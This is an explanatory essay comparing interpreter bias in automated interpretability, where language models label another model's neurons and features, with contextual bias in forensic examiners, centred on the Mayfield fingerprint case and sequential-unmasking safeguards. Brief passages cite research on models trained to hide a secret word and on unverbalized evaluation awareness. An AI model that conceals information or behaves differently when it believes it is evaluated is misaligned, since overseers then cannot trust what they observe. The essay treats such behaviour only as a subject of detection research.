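# Interpreter Bias in Automated Interpretability, and What Forensic Safeguards Can Do About It

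## How a language model explains another model's internals

In automated interpretability, one language model describes in ordinary words what happens inside another. The model being studied is the target model, and the model that writes the description is the interpreter. Researchers took up the method because large models have far too many internal parts for people to inspect one at a time. In 2023, OpenAI published machine-written descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model. A description is usually a short phrase, such as "legal terms and court case references". Researchers hope to use such descriptions for tasks ranging from editing a model's behaviour to finding signs of dishonesty in it.

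An interpreter's description of another model can also reflect the interpreter's own training. A model trained on many pages about courts and contracts can readily produce the phrase "legal terms", perhaps on little evidence. The target may really compute something that matches the phrase, but the phrase may also come mostly from the interpreter's training or from a hint in its instructions. Interpreter bias is error that enters a description from either of these two sources. Forensic science has long dealt with a similar problem in human examiners.

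### What there is to explain

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, the list has 512 entries. In a transformer, the standard design, layers pass information to one another by adding their results to a running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the residual stream as a shared channel that each component reads from and writes to. Most of the methods below take their activations from this stream.

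A neuron is a single entry in one of the intermediate lists inside a layer. It is easiest to interpret when it tracks one concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes its value. Many neurons instead respond to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human observer, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over a combination of neurons.

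Such a combination is a direction in activation space, and a feature is a direction that researchers take to stand for one concept. To find features they often train a second, much simpler network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, set it up as follows. The autoencoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths c₁, c₂, and so on. It then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the feature directions f₁, f₂, … in those strengths:

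x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + …). The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of features, and α sets the balance between them. This produces a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 9B model has about 131,000 entries, with fewer than 60 active on any one token.

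The autoencoder produces numbered directions, which a person or a model then has to name. The names always come from the interpreter's vocabulary, even when they fit the target well. Barez and colleagues point out that a model's concepts need not have any natural human description.

### The explainer pipeline

An explainer is an interpreter that reads text. It sees the target's activations only as numbers attached to snippets on which a neuron or feature was active. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), with GPT-4 as the explainer and GPT-2 XL as the target. They ran 50,000 texts through the target and kept the 20 that activated a given neuron most. They showed GPT-4 strongly activating text with each token's activation, and asked for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Atkinson and Feucht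 (2024) give a readable account of the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*.

A further model, the simulator, then receives the explanation and some text, but no activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real values, and 0 means there is no linear relation. Bills and colleagues also tried a more computationally demanding test, in which they replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the target's output changed, but they relied on the correlation for most of the work.

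Cunningham and colleagues adapted the method to SAE features, and in their version a label can be based on very little text. They took one 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and rescaled the feature's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 wrote its description from five of the top 20 fragments. GPT-3.5 then simulated the feature on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones. This mix was a compromise, because most features are active so rarely that a small random sample would probably miss them. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. In that set, the feature labeled "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19.

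The vast majority of neuron explanations also scored poorly, as OpenAI acknowledged. It counted over 1,000 neurons, out of 307,200, with explanations that scored at least 0.8. Even a high score does not guarantee a faithful description. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found substantial error rates among explanations that scored above 0.8.

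Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) scaled up the pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens through the target and its autoencoder. For each feature, they showed 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the active words marked, to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. At their prices, describing a million features cost about $200.

A July 2024 post by EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, shows some of the marked snippets. The active words are "over the moon" in one, "till the cows come home" in another, and "than meets the eye" in a third. The obvious description is "idioms", and a model can give it only if it already has the concept of an idiom. The explainer is useful because it has stored knowledge like this.

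The choice of snippets also affects the explanation. Paulo and colleagues found that explainers shown only the examples that activated a feature most strongly wrote precise descriptions that missed its weaker activity. Examples drawn from the whole range of activation strengths led to descriptions that covered more of the feature's activity but were sometimes too broad to mean much.

They also changed what a score measures. They argued that because a feature is inactive on nearly all text, its description should work as a classifier that separates text that activates the feature from text that doesn't. They added five scores to the original one.

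| Score | What the scoring model does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the feature's strength on every token | Correlation with the real strengths |
| Detection | Picks out the snippets on which the feature is active | Correct sorting of whole snippets |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked words in a snippet are the active ones | Correct sorting of markings |
| Surprisal | Predicts the snippet's text, with the description and then with a dummy description | A larger gain on active snippets than on inactive ones |
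| Embedding | Measures the similarity between description and snippet | Higher similarity for active snippets |
| Intervention | Rates how probable the description is, given text the target wrote while researchers altered the feature | A higher rating than for the target's ordinary text |

EleutherAI illustrates the classifier idea with a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad because it also matches many cases where the feature is inactive. "Stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses "stop" after "won't". Simulation can fail to penalize the broad description because its samples are mostly text where the feature is active and seldom include the false matches.

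Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. Fuzzing agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Intervention scoring covers a different kind of feature, such as one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation, though the text that activates it follows no simple pattern. An explainer given only the activating text has little evidence of what such a feature does.

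### Verbalizers and research agents

A verbalizer takes the target's activations as input instead of the snippets. In *Patchscopes* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues did this without training. They ran the target on one prompt and copied the activation of a chosen token. In a separate run on a second prompt containing a placeholder, they overwrote the placeholder's activation with the copied one and let the model continue generating text. When they applied this layer by layer to the last word of "Alexander the Great", the model described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

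Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the patch can add information. Suppose the second prompt is "The capital of X is", with the activation for France in place of X. If the model answers "Paris", the activation was enough to identify France, but it's unclear whether it also contained the name of the capital, since the later layers could have supplied that.

In LatentQA, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt also train the interpreter on examples that pair activations with questions and answers. In one set of examples, the activations come from a conversation in which an assistant has hidden instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and the question might be about the assistant's tone.

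An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model that answers a wide range of plain-English questions about the target's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples that mixed LatentQA's questions with yes-or-no classification and with guessing the words before or after a set of activations. The researchers put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and, early in processing, add the target's activations at those positions, rescaled to match the size of the activations already there. On models trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model.

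Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses because it was not trained to express uncertainty. A confabulation is a fluent, specific claim that the evidence does not support, and it reads just like a correct answer. Correct answers can also mislead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text, as any reader could. An oracle can also fail to report information that is present, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words.

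Research agents also run experiments. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that it wanted models to form and test hypotheses as a human researcher would. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early example, MAIA. When asked what neuron 42 in an image model responds to, for example, MAIA retrieves the images that activate the neuron most, generates new images or edits old ones to test a guess, and logs the results for the next round. Agents can also use other interpreters as tools. Karvonen and colleagues connected their oracle to an auditing agent, which received the oracle's answer, itself a guess, as part of its instructions and wrote a hypothesis about how training had changed the target.

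### Stored prior and supplied context

Feldhus and Kopf observe in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) that machine-written descriptions are highly sensitive both to the wording of the prompt and to which model writes them. Each of these can bias a description independently of the other.

An interpreter's prior is what it would rate as likely before receiving any evidence from the target. The prior depends on parametric knowledge, the information stored in the model's weights during training, so it changes when a different model is used as the interpreter. The context consists of the instructions, background facts, earlier results and suggestions that accompany the evidence, and it changes with the prompt. For example, Paulo and colleagues' prompt tells the interpreter it is a "meticulous AI researcher" and asks for a concise description. Contextual bias occurs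 when information that should be irrelevant to a judgment changes it.

The order of the options in a question can bias an interpreter model's answer. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an activation oracle whether the target model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. They asked with the options in both orders and averaged the results to cancel a bias towards the option mentioned last.

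EleutherAI gave its explainers extra material, such as the words that a feature makes the target model more likely to write next. On average this did not improve scores much, and the explainers' descriptions tended to be vaguer and to focus on extraneous details. But it helped with one feature whose snippets showed only function words and punctuation. The list of promoted words ("her", "she", "herself") led the explainer to the right answer.

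Researchers can withhold context from an interpreter model more easily than knowledge stored in its weights. If a sentence in the prompt worries them, they can delete it and run the model again, but they cannot remove the model's knowledge of contract law for a single judgment. Telling the model to disregard that knowledge only adds context, which it processes with the same weights. Switching to another interpreter replaces one model's prior with another's.

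### How much the prior matters

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, shows when this is serious. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of another before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

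In an invented example, a feature stands for either legal language or formal register, the stiff style of official writing. The snippets that activate it are mostly contracts and court rulings, which are both legal and formal. Both hypotheses therefore predict them, and the evidence favours "legal language" by only 1.5 to 1. Before seeing the snippets, interpreter A puts the odds of legal language over formal register at 9 to 1, because it treats legal features as much more common. Interpreter B puts them at 1 to 4. The last column of the table shows what would happen with much stronger evidence.

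| | Before the evidence | Likelihood ratio 1.5 | Likelihood ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter A | 9 to 1 (90%) | 13.5 to 1 (93%) | 900 to 1 (99.9%) |
| Interpreter B | 1 to 4 (20%) | 0.375 to 1 (27%) | 25 to 1 (96%) |

From the same weak snippets, A concludes "legal language" and B concludes "formal register", each having barely moved from its prior. If each reports only its favourite explanation, as explainers usually do, the reader gets two confident phrases and no sign that the evidence hardly distinguished between them. With a likelihood ratio of 100, both give the same answer, and the 66-point gap between them shrinks to about 4. At a ratio of exactly 1, the evidence favours neither explanation and each interpreter returns its own prior. Language models do not literally do this calculation, and their real priors are hard to measure, but the arithmetic is still a sound guide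 to where trouble will appear, because priors matter most where evidence is weak.

Better evidence would be text that fits only one of the two hypotheses, such as a formal letter of condolence or a slangy message about a lawsuit. A set of top-activating snippets may contain neither. An agent that can write its own test texts could produce both if it thinks of the other hypothesis.

A prior can make an interpreter more accurate. If legal features outnumber formal-register features nine to one in that part of the target, A's 93% is the right figure and B is inaccurate. The prior does harm when it is wrong for the target, for example when it favors common human concepts but the target has learned something stranger.

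A's prior also does harm when someone mistakes it for evidence. Suppose a safety reviewer shares A's starting odds of 9 to 1 and hears only that A is now 93% sure, or 13.5 to 1. If she treats those odds as new evidence and multiplies her own odds by them, she gets 121.5 to 1, or just over 99%, because she has counted the same prior twice. If A had reported only the likelihood ratio of 1.5, she would have reached 93%.

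## What forensic experiments and casework show about expectation

When a second fingerprint examiner checks a match knowing that a colleague has already declared it, the second opinion may add little to the first. A laboratory that treats the two as independent makes the safety reviewer's mistake of counting one opinion twice. Examiners compare a latent print, the often smudged mark from a crime scene, with an exemplar, a clean print from a known person. The comparison depends on judgment, and for about two decades psychologists have tested how far an examiner's expectations can alter that judgment. One of the best-documented cases of this is an FBI error from 2004.

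### The Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, bombs exploded on commuter trains in Madrid. Spanish police found fingerprints on a plastic bag of detonators and sent images to the FBI. An examiner named Green marked seven features of one print and searched for it in a database covering more than 47 million people. The search returned 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon, whose prints were on file from his military service and an arrest as a teenager. Green compared the two prints in detail and declared a match. A second examiner, who knew Green's conclusion, verified it, and the head of the unit reviewed the result and agreed.

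The Spanish police reported a negative result on 13 April. Two days later the FBI laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident", and on 6 May agents arrested Mayfield. On 19 May a court-appointed fingerprint expert also concluded that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The FBI withdrew its identification five days later.

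Once investigators had Daoud's prints, they could compare what the examiners had seen with the finger that left the mark, which is seldom possible. The fullest account is *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, a 2006 review by the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General. Green had charted 15 points of agreement, mostly places where a ridge ends or splits. Ten of them also fitted Daoud's finger, so the two men did have unusually similar prints. The other five matched nothing on Daoud's finger, and there is no sign that Green had noticed them before he saw Mayfield's print.

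After seeing Mayfield's print, Green also revised five of the seven features he had entered for the database search. He changed three splits to endings and one ending to a split, and moved another ending over by one ridge. All five changes brought his reading of the latent print closer to Mayfield's print, but in four of them his first reading had been correct. The investigators called this circular reasoning, in which an examiner uses the exemplar to decide what the latent print shows and then counts the result as agreement between the two.

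The examiners likewise counted the tiniest details, such as pores and the shapes of ridge edges, when they seemed to agree with Mayfield's print, and apparently put the rest down to distortion. None of the details they counted matched anything on Daoud's finger.

The official inquiries reached different conclusions about the verification. In June 2004 the FBI convened an international panel of fingerprint experts, several of whom thought that knowing Green's conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence for that. The verifier had declined an interview and left no notes. The office also gave weight to the court's expert, who was under no pressure to agree with FBI colleagues but still reached the same conclusion.

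But the court had asked this expert to review the FBI's identification, so he too knew its conclusion. He later described how his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His error suggests that the mistake did not require pressure from colleagues, but knowing the earlier result may still have influenced him. The head of the FBI unit admitted that his high regard for the first two examiners had biased his own review. He also told the investigators that since 2001 he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had completed thousands of identifications. That record could mean that the first examiners were very careful or that the verifiers seldom caught mistakes.

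When they declared the match, the examiners did not know that Mayfield was a Muslim. They learned this during the investigation, and also learned that he had represented a convicted terrorist. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that this information probably made them slower to reconsider. It found no evidence that the pressure of a terrorism case caused the original error. Green had searched at least seven other prints from Madrid under the same pressure without declaring a match.

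### Retesting examiners on their own matches

A within-subject experiment can test the effect of expectation in a way the Mayfield case cannot, because nobody can rerun that case with examiners who expect nothing. In the experiment, the same person judges the same evidence twice with different background information, so differences in skill between people cannot explain a change in the answer.

Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, proposed an experiment to David Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory. It would test whether examiners stood by their earlier matches. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, Charlton was certain they would and urged Dror not to waste his time.

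Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. They took from the archives a pair of prints that each examiner had matched in a real investigation in 2000. Two other experts, who received no background information, independently confirmed all five matches. The five examiners had agreed to be tested at some point in the following 12 months but did not know when. A colleague gave each of them the old pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The examiners could take as much time as they wanted and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints.

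One examiner again found a match. Of the four who changed their minds, three decided that the prints definitely did not match, and one found too little information to decide.

The experiment had no condition in which the examiners judged their old prints again without the misleading story. Some of them might have changed their minds anyway. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which examiners who received the same fingerprint evidence twice reached different conclusions about 10% of the time. At that rate, four or more of five examiners would change their minds by chance in about one in 2,200 experiments. If the prints were so difficult that examiners changed their minds half the time, this would happen in nearly one in five. The prints were probably not that difficult, because two outside experts had confirmed each pair.

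So the story very probably had an effect, but five examiners are too few to show how large it was. Four of the five changed their conclusions, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 28% to 99%. Dror and colleagues argued that even if the sample were ten times as large and no other examiner changed, roughly 10% of experts would still be shown to be susceptible. That is no higher than the ordinary rate of inconsistency, so such a result would be hard to interpret without a comparison group.

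The story was also extreme, because the examiners were told that the right answer was already known. Dror and Charlton used more ordinary hints in *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), telling examiners that a suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. Six experienced examiners each judged eight sets of prints. They changed 17% of their own earlier judgments, according to Stewart and Kukucka (2025) in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. That is at most about eight changes in 48 judgments. If examiners changed 10% of their judgments through ordinary inconsistency, eight or more changes in 48 would still occur about one time in ten. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the first that the hints caused the changes.

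The error rate in real cases also depends on how often examiners receive misleading information and how often the prints are unclear enough for it to matter, so neither percentage measures that rate. If, for illustration, 5% of cases came with misleading information, a fifth of those involved unclear prints, and the information then changed a quarter of the judgments, bias would alter one case in 400. If half of all cases came with misleading information, bias would alter one in 40. The experiments provide evidence only about how often the information changes judgments when prints are unclear. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, cites a finding that fingerprint examiners learn about a suspect's criminal history more than 40% of the time, but this information is not always misleading, because a criminal history can point towards the right person.

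### DNA mixtures and faces

Even DNA analysis, which has a reputation for being more objective, can require a good deal of interpretation when the sample is a mixture of several people's DNA. Dror and Hampikian (2011) took a mixture from a real criminal case in which one suspect had accepted a plea bargain. The laboratory's analysts knew about the bargain and had concluded that a second suspect could not be ruled out as a contributor. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 other analysts without the background of the case. Twelve ruled out the second suspect, four found the data inconclusive, and one agreed with the laboratory.

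This experiment compared different people, so it lacks the main strength of the fingerprint experiments. The 17 analysts disagreed among themselves even though none of them knew the story, so part of their disagreement with the laboratory may have been the same kind of variation. The result is good evidence that interpreting this mixture was subjective, but weaker evidence that the plea bargain caused the laboratory's answer.

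The research now extends well beyond fingerprints and DNA. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko of 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines, which reports an influence of confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one already believes. With that many studies, the effect is unlikely to be limited to one laboratory or one kind of evidence. The number of studies does not measure the size of the effect, however, and journals may be more likely to publish experiments that find bias than those that find none.

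Larger experiments usually have to use members of the public. Stewart and Kukucka recruited 149 people for two simulated facial recognition searches. In each search, participants compared a perpetrator's face with three candidates, all presumably innocent, that the software had supposedly found. Each candidate came with a made-up similarity score in one search and a made-up biographical detail in the other. The researchers assigned these at random, so real differences between the faces should have averaged out.

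| Information shown with the face | Mean similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Software score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Software score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Software score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison when the crime happened | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The shares count only participants who picked one of the three candidates, 110 in the search with scores and 84 in the search with biographies. The scores changed how similar the faces looked but had no detectable effect on whom the participants identified. In the search with biographies, participants identified the man with a criminal record about twice as often as either of the others, but the overall effect on similarity ratings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058).

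Participants did not rate a candidate lower or pick him less often when his biography said he was in prison at the time of the crime, even though this should have cleared him. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed the word "prison" but overlooked the dates. Inattention is plausible, since only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item attention check. It is also unclear from the experiment why scores and biographies had different effects, because the search with scores used only white faces and the search with biographies used only Black faces.

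Information from outside the evidence can also make people more accurate. Curley and colleagues showed 195 people 36 short CCTV-style clips and asked whether a face shown afterwards was the person in the clip. For some clips, participants first read a statement that the face matched, supposedly the opinion of someone with exceptional face recognition skills. For others, they read that it did not match, or read nothing. When the face did belong to the person in the clip, the statement that it matched made participants more accurate, more confident and faster. Being better at recognising faces did not reduce the statement's influence.

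Stewart and Kukucka object that an examiner who is right because of a hint adds nothing to the hint. If the hint was the suspect's criminal record, the court will think it has expert evidence about a face or a fingerprint when it has only received the record a second time. Whether examiners should therefore work without such information is still in dispute. The same problem arises when an interpreter's explanation is right because its prior happened to suit the target.

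Members of the public are a poor substitute for professionals in some respects. Stewart and Kukucka note evidence that trained facial examiners decide more cautiously than novices, which would prevent some false identifications. But they also cite an experiment at a mock crime scene in which biasing information affected experienced investigators as much as students. They know of no other study that compares the two groups directly. Experience may make examiners more accurate without making them less suggestible.

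### Why unclear evidence is most exposed

Bayes' rule partly explains this, since a prior matters most when the evidence is weak. Curley and colleagues propose that people judge in a similar way, weighing expectation and evidence together and relying less on expectation as the evidence gets stronger.

Experiments with several kinds of evidence fit this account. Stewart and Kukucka cite studies in which outside information influenced judgments more when fingerprints were difficult, bite marks were distorted or incomplete, or lie-detector charts were inconclusive. In earlier experiments by Dror's group, emotional information about a crime led university students to declare more matches when fingerprints were unclear, but it had very little effect when the prints clearly matched or clearly didn't.

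Bayes' rule explains only part of what went wrong in the Mayfield case. It treats the prior and the evidence as separate, so a strong prior leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged, but Green's expectation changed how he read the evidence. Suppose, for simplicity, that each point of agreement doubles the odds of a match. The five points that were not on Daoud's finger would then multiply the odds by 32, and in the record they would look exactly like the ten real similarities. Dror calls the room a method leaves for judgment "forensic degrees of freedom". A blurred ridge leaves a lot of room, because an examiner can defensibly call it an ending, a split or a smudge.

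Unclear evidence is even more dangerous when the suspect comes from a database search. If one person in ten million had a finger this similar to the Madrid print, a database of 47 million people would contain four or five of them, and the search would find those people and present them to an examiner. One member of the FBI's panel had spent 14 years on a board that investigated false identifications by certified examiners. All but one of the 25 to 30 he encountered involved a candidate from a database search. He did not say what share of all comparisons begin with such a search, so these cases do not show how much riskier the searches are.

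The order in which a program lists candidates can also create an expectation. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which Dror and other researchers shuffled the results of real database searches before examiners saw them. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was the right one. A language model that explains a feature also works from examples that a program has selected and ranked. When those examples fit several descriptions, the model's expectations could similarly affect which one it chooses.

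### From one biased judgment to several

Verification protects against error only if the verifier can err independently of the first examiner. Suppose each examiner wrongly declares a match in one comparison out of 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same pair once in 10,000 comparisons. If the verifier repeats half of the first examiner's mistakes because he or she knows the first examiner's conclusion, both will be wrong about once in 200. If the verifier always agrees, verification doesn't change the error rate and only makes the result look more certain.

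Dror uses the term "bias cascade" for a bias that spreads through several stages of an investigation. For example, a crime scene investigator learns that a suspect has a criminal record, and this affects which samples the investigator collects. The investigator then mentions the record to the fingerprint examiner, and it affects the fingerprint comparison too. Verification is also a cascade in Dror's sense when the verifier knows the first examiner's result, because whatever misled the first examiner can also mislead the second.

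In a bias snowball, each stage passes on the bias it received and adds its own. Dror's example begins with an eyewitness who identifies a suspect. A DNA analyst hears about the identification and leans towards concluding that the suspect contributed to a DNA mixture. The fingerprint examiner then hears about both the eyewitness and the DNA result, which seem to be two separate reasons to expect a match, although the DNA result depends partly on the eyewitness.

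The court then counts the eyewitness more than once. Suppose the identification multiplies the odds of guilt by 10, and the DNA on its own would double them. Together they should multiply the odds by 20. An analyst influenced by the eyewitness's account might report the DNA as if it alone multiplied the odds by 20. The jury also hears the eyewitness and multiplies by 10 again, for a total of 200.

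Dror's paper explains how such cascades could arise but does not measure them, and the fingerprint and DNA experiments tested one judgment at a time. The best evidence for a cascade in the Mayfield case is the unit chief's admission, but he was reviewing the match informally and had no duty to verify it. No one knows how often cascades change the outcome of real cases, partly because courts seldom learn who really left a print. In an automated audit, an agent that receives an activation oracle's guess in its instructions is in much the same position as a verifier who has already heard the first result.

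In April 2024, an Oregon circuit court barred prosecutors from presenting evidence that a second firearms examiner had verified the first examiner's conclusions. The court saw reason to question the verification's value because the second examiner had known those conclusions before starting work.

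## The procedures forensic science devised, and how well they have been tested

Blind verification, in which the second examiner works without knowing the first examiner's result, is a known remedy for the Oregon court's objection. Forensic scientists have proposed other safeguards, which restrict what examiners learn about a case, control when they learn it, or hide the suspect's sample among other samples. The experiments on expectation give good reason to want such safeguards, but far fewer experiments have tested whether the safeguards make conclusions more accurate.

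### Case managers

*Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed that DNA laboratories have a case manager read the file so that the analyst doesn't have to. The manager decides which items to test and how, and can supervise the work until it produces a DNA profile. The analyst, who receives only the information the task requires, then interprets the profile.

Information is task-relevant if an examiner needs it to establish or interpret the facts of the evidence. Kunkler and Roy (2023), in *Reducing the impact of cognitive bias in decision making*, give the example of clothing that lay in a desert for several months. An examiner comparing its fibres needs to know this because it could explain why their colour has faded. A confession or a criminal record doesn't help anyone compare fibres, so it is task-irrelevant. Kunkler and Roy also describe phone pictures of a suspect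 spraying graffiti. If the examiner only has to compare the symbols with earlier graffiti, whoever submits the pictures can crop the suspect out.

The manager still has all the biasing information, and it may affect which items they send for testing. A manager can also accidentally reveal some of it to the analyst, which is why Krane and colleagues suggested an information firewall between the two. The case for managers is mainly an inference from the experiments on expectation. If irrelevant information changes examiners' judgments, they should do better without it. This is a sound reason to try using managers, but it doesn't show how many errors they would prevent.

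### Examining the trace before the reference

Some biasing information is also essential. An examiner cannot compare a latent print with a suspect's print without looking at the suspect's print, although Mayfield's print led Green to reread the one from Madrid. Sequential unmasking delays such information instead of withholding it. For DNA, Krane and colleagues set out these steps:

1. The analyst interprets the crime scene sample alone. This means listing its alleles (variants of the DNA at particular locations), estimating how many people contributed, and judging how likely it is that the test missed some of their alleles.
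2. The analyst writes down which alleles would include or exclude a person as a contributor.
3. The analyst receives the profile of anyone who should be in the sample, such as the victim of a sexual assault, and updates the list for the unknown contributor.
4. The laboratory calculates how common people who fit that list are in the relevant populations.
5. Only then does the analyst see the suspects' profiles and check whether they fit.

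The order prevents the analyst from adjusting the list to suit a suspect. An analyst who already knows that the suspect has an allele absent from the sample may decide that the test missed it, and so not exclude the suspect. The laboratory's figure for how rare a matching profile is would then be misleading, because the analyst loosened the criteria for this one person. Krane and colleagues point out that analysts already interpret samples without a reference profile when the police have no suspect and search a database.

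Their version let examiners make any later change to the first analysis, provided they documented it. In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) objected that documentation only makes a biased change easier to see. Their linear sequential unmasking (LSU) also requires examiners to record how confident they are in their first analysis, and limits what they can change after seeing the reference.

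The proposal doesn't specify what form the limit should take. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or allow additions but no deletions. It could also tie the limit to confidence, so that an examiner may revise a tentative reading but needs a blind review by a colleague to revise a confident one. If the first analysis contains many low-confidence readings, several examiners could analyse the trace separately and agree on an analysis before any of them sees the reference.

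The Mayfield case illustrates why Dror, Thompson and colleagues wanted to restrict changes to earlier readings but not ban them. A ban would have kept the four correct readings that Green later altered, but it would also have kept one mistake. According to Dror, the FBI laboratory moved towards a more linear approach, partly because of the official findings about circular reasoning.

Both proposals appeared as letters to a journal, and neither reported a trial. In reply to the 2008 letter, Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, wrote that nobody knew how often bias affected DNA analysis, so a laboratory that adopted the procedure would not know whether it had helped. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at Canada's border agency, reviewed the experiments that Krane and colleagues had cited and found that several had used students as participants. One of these, with 48 forensic science students, had found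 no effect of context on fingerprint analysis.

Ostrum also noted that when professional examiners changed their decisions, they mostly abandoned matches. By Krane and colleagues' count, the six examiners in Dror and Charlton's 2006 experiment abandoned five of 24 earlier matches but only one of 24 earlier exclusions. Ostrum thought it unwise to introduce a remedy before understanding the problem, because the remedy might be worse than the problem.

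Krane and colleagues replied that the police usually submit evidence they think is incriminating, so hints in real cases tend to favour a match. They argued that sequential unmasking costs virtually nothing and that anyone who denies the importance of bias should have to prove its absence. This is a reasonable defence of a low-cost precaution, but it does not address Wells's point about measuring the benefit. The precaution may also cost more than Krane and colleagues suggest, since Kunkler and Roy warn that new laboratory protocols of this kind can take considerable resources.

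### Ordering all the information in a case

LSU suits comparisons between a trace and a reference, but a pathologist often has no reference sample, only a body, a medical history and a police account. In 2021, Dror and Kukucka therefore expanded the method into LSU-E, which orders all the information in a case by three criteria: biasing power, objectivity and relevance. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), a short guide from CSAFE, a US centre for forensic statistics, defines biasing power as how strongly the information might dispose an analyst to a particular conclusion, objectivity as how little its meaning could differ between analysts, and relevance as how essential it is to the task. The least biasing, most objective and most relevant information comes first.

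Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned this into a worksheet. The user names each piece of information and its source, rates the information from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and describes how to limit any harm it might do. The worksheet rates subjectivity and irrelevance, so low numbers are better throughout. The paper also rates common kinds of information, drawing on published experiments. The table applies these general ratings to the Madrid fingerprint.

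| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | What the examiner or laboratory could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latent print from the bag | 1 | 3 | 1 | Analyse it first and record the result |
| Mayfield's print | 4 | 4 | 1 | Look at it only after recording that analysis |
| The ranking from the database search | 4 | 4 | 3 | Shuffle the candidates or hide their ranks |
| Green's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 | Withhold it from the verifier |
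| Mayfield's religion and legal work | 4 | 4 | 5 | Withhold it from everyone comparing the prints |

For the verifier, the worksheet would list Green's conclusion and record that it came from a colleague. The ratings of 4, 3 and 5 mean that the conclusion is likely to sway the verifier and is irrelevant to the task. If this verifier has already heard the result, the obvious strategy is to have someone else do the verification. The examiners received the last item in the table only after they had declared the match, so withholding it could at most have helped them reconsider sooner.

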